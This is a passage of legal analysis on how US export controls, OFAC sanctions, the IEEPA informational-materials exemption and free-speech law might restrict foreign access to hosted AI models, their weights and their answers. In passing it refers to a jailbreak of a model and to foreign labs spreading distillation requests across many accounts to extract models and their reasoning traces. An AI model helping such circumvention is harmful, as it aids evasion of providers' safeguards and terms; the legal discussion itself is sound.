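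These entries apply to what a user receives, so they may not cover an AI agent's actions. BIS told a security consultant that running a testing tool from an American server against a foreign client's network was not an export, and said elsewhere in its FAQs that the EAR do not control services. An agent in Virginia that breaks into a foreign network might therefore export no controlled item, while a chatbot that explains how to do it might export one. The break-in could still be a crime under computer-misuse law.

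### Who exported an answer that nobody expected?

The translator, the engineer and the hospital administrator are all abroad, so none of them can be the US exporter. That leaves the AI provider, which sent the answer but did not choose its contents. A court would probably be more willing to call the AI provider an exporter than the computing provider in BIS's 2009 letter, because the AI provider's own model produces the information. If an American software company builds the model into a product and passes the answers on to foreign customers, that company might be the exporter instead.

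If a model's answer contains technology on the control list, the need for a licence depends on what the information is and where it goes, even if the provider did not know what the answer would contain. A federal appeals court held in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993) that the government could impose civil penalties for export violations without proving that the exporter knew of them. So a provider could, in theory, be fined for an answer that no human had read. Criminal penalties are much less likely, because prosecutors must prove that a violation was wilful.

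Knowledge matters more for end-use controls, which also apply to unlisted items, and for exceptions such as ACE. Awareness that something is highly probable counts as knowledge, and BIS infers that awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can be nearly certain that some answer will help a foreign weapons programme, but that is different from knowing it about a particular account. If the developer's own tests show that a certain kind of prompt reliably produces controlled information, and the developer does nothing about it, BIS could call that conscious disregard. Deleting records of users' prompts to avoid finding out would look like wilful avoidance.

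### From blocking answers to banning a model

BIS could tell a developer by letter that it needs a licence to send foreigners unpublished instructions for developing intrusion software. The developer could then train filters to refuse requests for them. These letters can cover unlisted items, so BIS could also include working exploit code if one of the end-use rules applied. Whether the government may forbid answers at all also depends on free-speech law.

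A ban on all foreign use needs further justification. Rozenshtein writes that Commerce would have to defend it "on prophylactic grounds", meaning that the developer's safeguards are too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so the only safe course is to stop all answers to foreign users. The ban's legality would therefore depend largely on how well the safeguards work.

The government has a reasonable argument that even a good filter can fail. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting past it on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give him about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But a provider can notice repeated attempts and close the account. A failure also supports the government's case only if it exposes something important. According to Anthropic, the June jailbreak exposed only minor flaws, which is weak justification for blocking harmless uses abroad, such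 as a translator in Jakarta translating a manual.

The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the June letter did not rest on this theory. The letter named the two models but did not mention individual answers or identify which controlled items those answers could help someone develop. The essay adds that answers the model has not yet written are only "potential access", which BIS said in 2016 was not a release. The first objection is stronger, because a licence requirement always concerns future exports. BIS did not have to wait for Nvidia to ship a chip before requiring a licence for it, but it knew what the chip was. It could not know what the answer to a question nobody had yet asked would contain, and nearly all of the answers that the June order stopped would have contained nothing controlled.

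### Distillation in practice

The government might reply that the answers are dangerous in bulk, because a laboratory can collect enough of them to distil the model. Distillation is an ordinary research method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about laboratories that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic made further accusations against Chinese companies in early 2026. A White House memorandum that April, signed by the science adviser Michael Kratsios, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, principally in China. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's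 claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which co-wrote the risk framework for open-weight models mentioned earlier. CyberInsider reports that the companies' campaigns had run since at least late 2024 and involved billions of tokens and millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop describes systems that spread the requests across many accounts and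 platforms.

The advisory is an accusation by agencies with access to secret intelligence, and the companies have not had a chance to test the evidence in court. It also does not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's view that abilities gained through distillation may not last as developers get better at detecting it.

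### Can many answers amount to the model?

Most of the answers a distiller collects would be lawful to send to almost anyone. The collection would therefore be a controlled export only if a whole could be controlled when its parts are not. The 400-megahertz example suggests it cannot, because BIS classifies the five techniques one by one, and A, B and C stay uncontrolled even when a manufacturer combines them with D and E.

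The government could argue that a few million answers form a training set, which is information necessary to develop a new model. That seems plausible under the broad definition of technology. But the Commerce Control List covers only technology "required" for a listed item, and BIS removed the entry for model weights in November 2026. Until BIS lists models again, there is no listed model for which a training set could be required.

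The other argument is that giving a user access to a model releases the model itself, because she can distil it. The advisory has strengthened this argument since June, when Harvard Law Review could treat extraction as only a possibility. Distillers may also get more than answers. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic has accused distillers of extracting its models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem. A trace reveals more about how a model solves problems than the answer alone.

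The essay's comparison with object code still holds despite this evidence. Engineers do reverse-engineer commercial software, so proof that distillation happens does not distinguish model answers from object code. But the exclusion for object code applies only inside the United States, so it does not cover a user in Shenzhen. The better reply in her case is that she never receives the original weights.

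The argument is also too broad, since any subscriber could in principle save a model's answers for training. If all access counted as a release because six companies ran coordinated campaigns, every provider with a foreign customer would be an exporter, even if that customer asked only ten questions a week.

Placing the six companies on the Entity List would be a more direct response. A provider would then usually need a licence to send them code or unpublished technical answers, even if these were not on the Commerce Control List. The requirement would not cover an essay on poetry, and it would be hard to apply to a company that used other people's accounts to hide its identity. Zhou reported in mid-October that the government had not listed any company over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile restricted users' ability to edit a conversation's history, which made its models' reasoning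 harder to extract.

### The bills on distillation

Congress is considering a bill that would punish companies that distil American models but would not settle whether a model's answers are technology. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's page on the bill.

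The bill H.R. 8283 would have the government look for extraction attacks on closed American models and publish a list of the attackers. Legisletter's *H.R. 8283* explains that the government would have 180 days to begin identifying them, and could put them and companies at least half owned by them on the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property in the United States. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would close a loophole in the chip controls, because a laboratory short of chips can copy the results of someone else's training.

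何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report, says the bill's definition of an attack relies too heavily on breach of a provider's terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. A company could face federal sanctions over a clause that a competitor had recently rewritten. The report describes an alternative that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. It also warns that the public list could rest on AI companies' accusations, and recommends publishing a summary of the evidence for each one. Both changes would make the bill fairer without protecting the conduct that the September advisory describes.

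The House had not passed the bill by late April, and on 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to enact it. A narrower bipartisan bill that appeared on 22 October would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on defending models against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

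## Can sanctions stop foreigners from using a hosted model?

Sanctions can stop particular foreign companies, or people in a particular country, from using a model hosted in the United States. They work better than export controls here because they cover services, so the government would not have to show that anything had left the server. They are poorly suited to blocking all foreigners at once, which Commerce tried to do in June 2026. OFAC's lists of services restricted for Russia and permitted for Iran do not mention AI models, so lawyers have to reason from rules about accounting software and email.

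### How a service becomes subject to sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers foreigners' interests in property, and regulations from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) count contracts and services as property. A programmer in Nairobi who subscribes to a hosted model has a contract with its provider, so sanctions could cover her subscription even if the model's weights never leave Virginia.

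Treasury could add hosted AI models to its sanctions on Russia without a new law or a new emergency. President Biden declared an emergency over Russia's conduct in April 2021. A year later, after the invasion of Ukraine, he issued Executive Order 14071, which bars Americans from supplying Russia with any category of services that the Treasury Secretary selects after consulting the State Department. OFAC adds categories through short documents called determinations. The one on software, reprinted in OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), is about two pages long and gave companies three months to comply.

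The other route is to list a particular person or company. A listing usually freezes the target's property in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with it, which includes selling it a subscription. The same restrictions apply to any company at least half owned by listed parties in total. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a laboratory and another owns 25 per cent, an American provider must refuse the laboratory too, even if it is not listed itself.

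### The ban on cloud software for Russia

The closest precedent for a ban on using a hosted model is OFAC's determination of 12 June 2024, which took effect that September. It bars Americans from supplying anyone in Russia with IT consultancy and design services. It also bars them from providing technical support and cloud access for enterprise management software, such as programs for customer records, supply chains and project management. The same ban covers design and manufacturing software, such as the programs engineers use to draw parts and buildings. OFAC (2024) said the aim was to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT systems.

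A Russian company may buy an online subscription to American software for keeping electronic health records, but not for planning its operations. Free, publicly available web applications such as email and spreadsheets remain legal, as do internet access and virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The determination also exempts services to Russian businesses that Americans own or control, and services for software that the Commerce Department allows companies to export to Russia.

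The ban depends on where the customer is, not on the customer's nationality. An American company may sell cloud design software to a Russian firm's subsidiary in another country, but if the parent ultimately receives the benefit, OFAC treats the sale as an indirect supply to Russia, which is also banned. An AI provider whose service fell under the ban would therefore have to worry about resellers as well as its own customers.

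OFAC designed the ban to complement BIS regulations on the same types of software, so that BIS would control the export of copies and OFAC would control use over the cloud. This division is good evidence that, in 2024, the government did not think export controls alone were enough to stop Russians from using software on an American server.

An ordinary subscription to a general-purpose chatbot probably falls outside the ban because, although it is a cloud service, a chatbot is not enterprise management or design software. A free version also resembles the free web applications that OFAC allows. The ban does block access to a model built into a banned product, because the provider is not allowed to supply the product at all.

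Coding is harder to classify. OFAC's definition of IT design services includes writing the code needed to create a software application. When a Russian company asks a hosted model to build its internal stock-control system, the model writes that code. OFAC could say that the provider has supplied custom software development, which is illegal whether a person or a model writes the code. The provider would reply that it sold a standard tool and that the customer developed the software. OFAC excludes retail sales of off-the-shelf software from this category, which helps the provider. But an AI agent that builds a finished system from a one-line request looks much more like a hired contractor than off-the-shelf software.

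The same problem arises with technical support. If a Russian engineer asks a chatbot why her design program keeps crashing, the answer is the kind of help that American support staff are not allowed to give her employer.

### Keeping internet tools available in Iran

By contrast, the sanctions on Iran bar Americans from exporting services to the country without OFAC's permission, so a provider needs permission for any use of its model there. OFAC gives much of that permission through general licences, which anyone who meets the terms can use without applying.

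In March 2010 OFAC permitted free services for personal communication over the internet, to help information reach ordinary Iranians (OFAC, *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations*, 2024). The U.S. Treasury expanded the permission in 2022, saying it wanted to help Iranians counter their government's surveillance and censorship. The current version, section 560.540 of the Iran regulations, covers both free and paid cloud services that support communication over the internet.

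OFAC (2024) lists chat, email, e-learning platforms and automated translation among its examples. Office software for writing documents can also qualify, but enterprise software such as a payroll program generally does not. Most services to the Iranian government remain illegal.

Someone in Tehran who uses a hosted model to translate a letter therefore has a good case that this is allowed. Using it to write an essay is probably similar to using a word processor. OFAC lists "chat" beside instant messaging and email, which suggests that the word refers to conversations between people, not with a model. Using a model to design a factory's control system has little to do with communication.

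A general-purpose model offers all these uses in the same text box. Under OFAC's rule for software bundles, a provider needs separate permission for any program in the bundle that doesn't qualify. That rule would be awkward if it applied to a model, but a model is one program with many uses, and OFAC has not explained how to treat that. A cautious provider could offer Iranians only a translation service built on its model.

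OFAC is less strict with providers that reach Iranians indirectly. Suppose a German company uses an American model to run a translation app with users in Iran. A cloud provider in the American developer's position has to check, from information it has in the ordinary course of business, that the German company is not under sanctions and that its app falls within a permitted category. OFAC does not generally expect the provider to investigate what each Iranian user does with the app.

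OFAC has tightened its sanctions on Iran considerably since August 2026. It suspended several general licences, including one that let American universities teach online courses to students in Iran. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) does not list section 560.540, so the permission for communication services remained in force. But two days later, OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) introduced a presumption against granting individual licences, except where the law requires otherwise or in cases such as risk to life. An AI provider that is unsure whether section 560.540 covers its model now has little chance of getting a licence to remove the doubt.

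OFAC can also narrow or suspend a general licence with little notice, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* (2026). The Cuba sanctions include a similar permission for internet communications. According to OFAC's explanation, quoted in *OFAC Cuba FAQ 785* (2024), the cloud services that can support these communications include virtual machines and software used over the internet.

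### Can the president treat every foreigner as a threat?

An IEEPA emergency requires a foreign threat. Foreign spies and criminals who might use a model built in California to attack American networks could meet that requirement, though the model itself does not. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over hacking from abroad, and Treasury has used it to freeze hackers' property. A president could use that emergency, or a new one, to stop Americans from providing AI services to a list of dangerous users.

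A ban on all foreign users is harder to justify because the president may use these powers only to deal with the declared threat, and a translator in Jakarta, for example, poses no such threat. The government would argue, as it could have in June, that a spy can pose as a translator from any country. This argument is stronger under IEEPA than under section 744.22 of the EAR, because IEEPA does not list countries or define a military-intelligence user. Judges also rarely question a president's finding that an emergency exists. Still, OFAC's programmes target places, named parties or kinds of conduct, and it has never run one against foreigners in general.

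Sanctions would also treat foreigners inside the United States differently than export controls do. OFAC's regulations normally count anyone physically in the country as a US person, regardless of citizenship, so the Kenyan student in Ohio would keep her subscription under an ordinary ban on services to Kenya. The president could perhaps write a broader order, since IEEPA covers the property interests of foreign nationals, but that would raise the same problem of checking citizenship that led Anthropic to cut off everyone in June.

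Another obstacle, according to Harvard Law Review, is that OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. This may reflect OFAC's practice more than a limit on its legal power, because IEEPA lets the president act by "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", which could include an instruction to one company. But OFAC usually acts through a public rule or a listing. If Treasury had done so in the June dispute, it would probably have had to restrict every American provider of similar models or name the foreign customers it feared.

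IEEPA's exemption for personal communications may also limit sanctions on hosted models. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on this exemption to block an attempt to ban TikTok, whose users send videos and messages to one another. The exemption fits prompts less well because they go to a company's computer instead of another person. It also excludes communications that transfer anything of value, as a paid subscription does. A user with a free account could argue that she pays nothing, but she still receives computing that costs the provider money. Users have a better argument under the exemption for informational materials, since a model's answers are mostly text.

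### What the tariff ruling changes

The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling limiting IEEPA would not prevent a ban on access to AI models. President Trump had used the statute to impose tariffs, and the Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), by six votes to three, that it does not authorise them.

Chief Justice Roberts relied on the text of IEEPA, which gives the president nine powers over foreign property and trade, such as the power to "regulate" and to "prevent or prohibit". The list doesn't include taxes or duties. A tariff is a tax, and when Congress lets a president impose one, it says so and sets limits. The government argued that a president who can ban imports must also be able to do something milder, such as tax them. The majority replied that taxing is a different kind of power because it raises revenue.

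This reasoning does not affect ordinary sanctions. The majority gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what IEEPA allows, and cited a 1995 order against groups that threatened the Middle East peace process. Cutting off foreign subscribers would be a prohibition of that kind. A president who wanted to charge them extra for American AI would need another statute, and the charge might violate the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

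Three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president needs clear permission from Congress to use an extraordinary power. They noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century. A challenger could point out that no president has used it to cut off all foreigners from an American product either. But the other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, and the three who relied on it stressed that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Banning transactions with foreigners is much closer than imposing tariffs to what presidents have long done under IEEPA.

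President Trump had declared an emergency over trade deficits with dozens of countries, but the Court resolved the tariff cases without deciding whether an emergency can involve nearly every country in the world.

### An order written for foreign technology

Harvard Law Review also considers Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019 under IEEPA. The order declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information and communications technology and services. That description seems to fit a model that finds weaknesses in software.

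The order's powers, however, concern technology from suppliers with ties to a foreign adversary. Commerce used them in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. The order would be a natural basis for stopping Americans from using a Chinese company's hosted model, but it gives Commerce little power to stop Chinese users from reaching an American model, because the supplier is American. A president would need to issue another order to use the same emergency for that purpose.

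### When companies go further than the law

AI companies already block many countries themselves. OpenAI's terms forbid using its services in places under an American embargo or for anyone sanctions prohibit dealing with. It also publishes a list of the countries it serves, which in 2025 left out China, Russia and Iran. In July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from places not on the list.

Some companies block more countries than American sanctions require. The sanctions do not forbid selling a chatbot subscription to an ordinary customer in China, and the ban on services to Russia largely does not cover general-purpose chatbots. But OFAC can fine a company that did not know its customer was under sanctions, so blocking a whole country is cheaper than checking each customer.

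In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to organisations more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology group therefore could not become a customer, even if all its staff were Singaporean and no government had accused it of anything. OFAC's ownership rule is much narrower and covers only companies owned by sanctioned parties. Under the Russian ban, a Russian group's subsidiary outside Russia could still buy American cloud software for its own use.

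Companies' own rules can also work against government policy. OFAC allows translation and communication services for Iranians because it wants them to have those services, but its general licence doesn't require companies to provide them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models in Iran in 2025. The laboratories described in the September 2026 advisory on distillation reached American models through other people's accounts and platforms, so the blocks hindered a student in Tehran more than a well-funded competitor in Beijing.

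## Does the exemption for informational materials protect models and their answers?

The exemption for informational materials probably stops the president from using sanctions against model weights that anyone can download. It probably does not protect a private sale of weights. Whether it protects a model's answers is less clear, because OFAC says the exemption covers only material that already exists when the parties make their deal, and a hosted model writes each answer on request. The exemption limits sanctions law, but most export controls rest on ECRA, and only one part of ECRA adopts it.

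### From books to broadcasts

The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, the section of IEEPA that lists the president's powers, gives the president no authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials", whether commercial or not. The law's examples include publications, films, phonograph records, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds, but the list begins with "including but not limited to", so other things can qualify.

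Before 1988, Americans who wanted to import Cuban books or films needed OFAC's permission, and commercial importers had to pay into a blocked account. Congress ended that with a clause that Representative Howard Berman sponsored in a large trade act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee endorsed the American Bar Association's principle that the government should not prohibit imports of ideas and information if the First Amendment protects their circulation. The committee thought the same principle should apply to exports.

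OFAC read the new clause narrowly. Its February 1989 regulations protected only information recorded "in tangible form" and left out telecommunications transmissions, which would have excluded a chatbot's answer. That May, customs agents searched the home and office of Ramon Cernuda, who had held several posts at the Cuban Museum in Miami, and seized about 200 paintings that appeared to come from Cuba. The government argued that paintings are aesthetic rather than informational. In *Cernuda v. Heavey* (1989), Judge Ryskamp disagreed and ordered the government to return the paintings. He wrote that art conveys information too, citing Picasso's *Guernica* and a buyer at a museum auction who had set fire to a painting because he considered it Marxist propaganda.

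The television network ABC lost a similar dispute in 1990, when a federal judge in New York let the Treasury refuse it a licence for exclusive live coverage of the Pan American Games in Havana.

In 1994 Congress rewrote the clause, adding artworks to the examples and protecting information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". So the government can hardly argue that a model's answer falls outside the exemption just because it is sent over the internet.

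### Material that already exists

OFAC kept another limit that matters more for AI. Its regulations do not exempt material that is "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction. They also exclude substantive or artistic changes to existing material, and services such as marketing and consulting. Without a licence, an American publisher can buy a finished novel from an Iranian author but cannot pay the author an advance to write one.

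In 2003 OFAC applied this limit to academic journals, taking the position that an American journal needed a licence to substantially edit papers from Iran. Publishers sued the following year, and OFAC then issued a general licence covering most of their work. That solved the practical problem but left open whether the exemption covers editing. A hosted model that reorganises an Iranian student's paper does much the same work as those editors.

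The Justice Department adopted the same limit in a 2025 rule, also based on IEEPA, that restricts sales of Americans' bulk personal data to countries such as China. In one of the rule's examples, a company agrees to build a dataset to a customer's specifications. The exemption does not apply, because the dataset does not exist when the parties sign the agreement. The department also goes further than OFAC by limiting the exemption to "expressive material", which excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive" (eCFR, *Information or informational materials*).

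### Chemical software for Iran

The leading case on OFAC's limit concerned software that worked a little like a model. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship, ran a Pennsylvania consulting company that sold ChemPlan, which the Justice Department's *Indictment* describes as a proprietary database and software system. According to Quimbee's case summary, *U.S. v. Amirnazmi*, he marketed it to Iranian buyers as a source of pricing and scientific information for building chemical plants.

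The jury found that ChemPlan had not been fully created when Amirnazmi made the deals, and it convicted him. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld OFAC's limit. *Court Upholds Iranian Trade Sanctions* (2011), a blog post on the ruling, explains that the court saw ChemPlan as a "dynamic" tool. ChemPlan projected demand from variables the user chose, and so helped Iran plan its industry.

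A hosted model also takes the user's input and returns a result that did not exist before. But the jury's finding was about the software itself, which Amirnazmi had not finished. A developer that sells a completed weight file could argue that, unlike ChemPlan, its product is finished.

The court upheld OFAC's limit as a permissible reading of the statute, without deciding whether it was the best one. In 2011, that was enough for an agency to win when a statute was unclear. The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in *Loper Bright*, though it left earlier decisions of this kind in place. Courts in the Third Circuit would still follow *Amirnazmi*, but a judge in Washington or California could decide independently whether Congress meant to protect only finished works.

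The government would then rely on a different section of IEEPA, which lets the president issue regulations "prescribing definitions". Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can give an agency the job of defining a term. A challenger would reply that this power covers only definitions the president needs to exercise his authority, and that he has no authority over what the exemption covers. The reply seems right where a definition narrows the exemption, but judges may still respect a reading that OFAC has held since the exemption was new.

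### The TikTok rulings

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to order a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. The Commerce Department then prohibited app stores from distributing TikTok and American companies from hosting it. It did not forbid anyone to post a video, and the government argued that it was regulating business deals, not information.

In *TikTok v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the ban on TikTok downloads hours before it took effect, and the remaining restrictions that December. He found that the films, photographs and news that users exchange are informational materials, and that cutting off the app would at least indirectly regulate them. The government also argued that the exemption does not cover exports prohibited by the espionage laws, but the judge did not accept that users' videos fell into that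 category.

Three people who earned money from their TikTok videos brought *Marland v. Trump* (2020) in Philadelphia. Judge Wendy Beetlestone reached the same conclusion a month after the first Washington ruling. She compared the videos to the films and photographs on Congress's list and blocked the restrictions on the companies that kept the app running.

Both judges were deciding early in the case whether to suspend the ban, so they ruled only that the challengers were likely to win. The Biden administration revoked the order in 2021 before any appeals court ruled. The decisions therefore carry less weight than *Amirnazmi*, but they concern an online service that the government had tried to shut down completely.

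TikTok's users had not yet filmed most of the videos that the ban would have stopped, but neither judge treated this as a reason to deny protection. Judge Beetlestone's court is in the Third Circuit, so *Amirnazmi* bound her. Her ruling is easiest to reconcile with *Amirnazmi* if the exemption protects a video because its maker finished it before sending it abroad, regardless of when TikTok signed its contract with a hosting company.

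### Weights that anyone can download

Published weights have the best claim to the exemption. The developer finishes the file before anyone downloads it and does nothing for any particular recipient. Congress listed CD-ROMs among the exempt materials, so a computer file can qualify. OFAC gave this view some support in 2022. After imposing sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, it said Americans could still copy the service's open-source code, post it online and teach people about it.

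The objection is that weights are not information in the sense Congress had in mind. People read, watch or listen to the items the exemption lists, whereas a weight file is useful because a computer can run it. Weights would probably fail the Justice Department's "expressive material" test. But the word "expressive" does not appear in IEEPA, and its phrase "any information" is broad and could cover a file of numbers. Researchers also publish weights partly so that others can study them.

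A sanctions order against publishing weights would therefore be legally risky for the government. An order banning related services, such as helping an Iranian company install a published model on its own servers, would be safer.

### Weights sold to one customer

The exemption could cover a private sale of model weights, since it applies to commercial trade and the weights may be as complete as a published file. But the terms of a typical sale weaken the developer's case. A foreign bank that buys a model usually wants the developer to tune it on the bank's documents, and OFAC would treat the tuned weights as either new material or a substantive alteration of old material. The case is also weaker for promised updates, which do not exist yet, and for technical support, which is a service.

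Some of OFAC's definitions also give unpublished software less protection. The definition for drug-trafficking sanctions, reprinted in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, mentions software that is "not publicly available" when describing exports outside the exemption. OFAC evidently thought that software sold to the public might count as informational material, but not software that a company keeps to itself, which a closed model's weights resemble. A developer could still argue that this wording covers only software subject to certain export controls, and most weights are not on the control list.

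### Answers written on demand

Under OFAC's limit, a model's answer is a very weak candidate for the exemption because it does not exist when the user sends her prompt. A subscriber may even pay in January for text that the model writes in June. The Justice Department's example of a made-to-order dataset is a close comparison, since there too the customer specifies what she wants and the company produces it. A government lawyer could argue that a hosted model is a service that produces text to order, and that presidents have long used IEEPA to ban services.

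The user's lawyer would first argue that the statute does not contain the words "fully created". Congress put news wire feeds on the list of exempt materials, and newspapers that subscribe to them pay for stories that have not yet been written. OFAC itself allows Americans to prepay for widely circulated magazines from sanctioned countries. Under the *TikTok* rulings, the government cannot avoid the exemption by banning the service that delivers information instead of the information itself. The lawyer could also argue that an answer, like a video, is complete by the time the user can read all of it.

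This last argument goes too far. Almost everything is complete by the time it crosses a border, so OFAC's limit would have almost no effect if only the moment of delivery counted. The magazine example is also imperfect, because a publisher prints one issue for everybody while a model writes for the person who asked. TikTok carried videos that its users had made, but an AI provider supplies the answer itself, which makes it look more like Amirnazmi than like TikTok.

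But the government has relied on the exemption in its own defense. In a lawsuit over sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the plaintiffs said they feared prosecution. The U.S. government's *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that they faced no credible threat, partly because IEEPA exempts informational materials. People mostly assist a court by writing new documents for it. An AI provider could ask why the exemption should reduce the plaintiffs' risk of prosecution but not its customers' risk.

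For an ordinary paid subscription, the government has the better argument as long as OFAC's limit stands. A complete ban on foreign use would be easier to challenge, because some of what a hosted model delivers already exists, such as quotations from a published article it retrieves through a search engine. A complete ban would block that material too. The *TikTok* judges also looked at the effect of the whole ban.

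An older case helps the government here. *Information Wants to Be Free*, an article on the exemption's early cases, describes how OFAC refused Daniel Walsh a licence to travel to Cuba to buy political posters. Walsh argued that the refusal indirectly regulated the posters, because he could not import them without travelling. The courts in Washington disagreed, holding that the travel restrictions affected posters only incidentally. The government could similarly argue that a ban on using a hosted model restricts a service and affects information only incidentally, though this is less convincing for a product whose output is nearly all text.

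### An exception that refers to a repealed law

The exemption does not cover exports "otherwise controlled" under the national security or foreign policy sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979, the main export statute before ECRA. The foreign policy controls limit the exemption only to the extent that they promote non-proliferation or anti-terrorism policies. Congress repealed both sections when it passed ECRA in 2018 but left the references to them in IEEPA.

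Read literally, the exception now covers nothing, because nothing can be controlled under a section that no longer exists. ECRA gives this reading some support, since it expressly redirected old references to the government's list of state sponsors of terrorism, which the 1979 act had also governed, but did nothing similar for the exemption. Courts are usually reluctant to fix a statute when Congress had the chance to do so.

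The government would answer that Congress meant to replace the export statute, not to widen an exemption in a different law. ECRA kept existing export regulations in force, so the controls the exception referred to continued under a new statute. Federal agencies have continued to act as if the exception survives. OFAC's definition in its Nicaragua sanctions, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Information or informational materials*, still cites the 1979 act. The Justice Department's newer rule drops the citation and makes the test whether an item is controlled for export for non-proliferation or anti-terrorism reasons.

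A court would probably prefer the government's reading. But an exception that covered nothing would do less damage than it seems, because ECRA would still require a licence to send missile drawings to Iran even if sanctions no longer covered them.

The dispute has little effect on most models, because the control list has no entry for their weights. It matters more for particular answers, such as unpublished instructions for making a listed machine that a model gives to someone in Iran. If the exception still applies, the user cannot rely on the exemption for those instructions, even if they otherwise qualify.

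### Does the exemption limit export controls?

The exemption limits only "the authority granted to the President by this section", which means IEEPA. But for many years it also applied to BIS, because the 1979 act had expired and presidents were using their emergency powers under IEEPA to keep the EAR in force.

In August 2013 BIS agreed that art American museums wanted to lend for an exhibition in Cuba was exempt. *Opinion Says Artwork Exports to Cuba Exempt from EAR* (2013), a report in the trade newsletter WTTL, quotes BIS's reason, that it "presently relies on IEEPA" for the Cuba embargo. But BIS also said that any ship carrying the art would need a licence. Export Law Blog protested that this defeated the ban on indirect regulation, since a museum cannot send a painting to Havana without transport.

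The reason BIS gave in 2013 no longer holds, because ECRA lets BIS run ordinary export controls without IEEPA. ECRA adopts the exemption only in section 4817, on emerging technology. Judges often infer from this kind of contrast that Congress left the exemption out of the other sections on purpose.

Part 744 of the EAR, which contains the rules on military-intelligence users and is-informed letters, still lists IEEPA among its legal authorities. This gives a challenger only a weak argument, because if ECRA alone is enough to support a rule, also citing IEEPA does not weaken it.

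Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, invoked the exemption in a lawsuit against the June order. Its complaint alleged that the order exceeded the government's authority under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Harvard Law Review reports that Legion argued in paragraphs 80 to 84 of the complaint that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, and considers the point arguable. Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on the argument.

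The government would probably reply that Lutnick invoked ECRA and the EAR, not IEEPA, but that does not help it with section 4817. Legion could also have argued that section 4817 refers to the text of IEEPA, not to OFAC's regulations, so the "fully created" limit should not apply to Commerce. The government would respond that OFAC was interpreting the same text, which must mean the same thing for Treasury and Commerce.

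Congress can avoid the exemption by passing a new statute, as it did in 2024 when it required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The Remote Access Security Act would likewise put remote access under ECRA. A licence requirement for hosted models under that act would have to satisfy the Constitution, but probably not the Berman Amendment.

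## Do free-speech rules limit these controls?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. It probably does not stop BIS from requiring a licence before a developer sells weights privately to a foreign company. It would make bans on publishing weights or on answering questions about particular subjects harder to impose, and it gives Americans a legal claim when an order about foreigners also cuts off their access. Unlike the exemption for informational materials, the First Amendment limits every statute, so Congress cannot override it by passing a new one.

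Courts have not settled whether a model's weights or answers are speech. The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when three Americans sued over the government's licence requirement for exporting encryption software.

### How courts test a restriction on speech

Judges first ask whether a law restricts speech at all. A safety rule for delivery vans does not, even if some of the vans carry newspapers, so courts will uphold it if it has a rational purpose.

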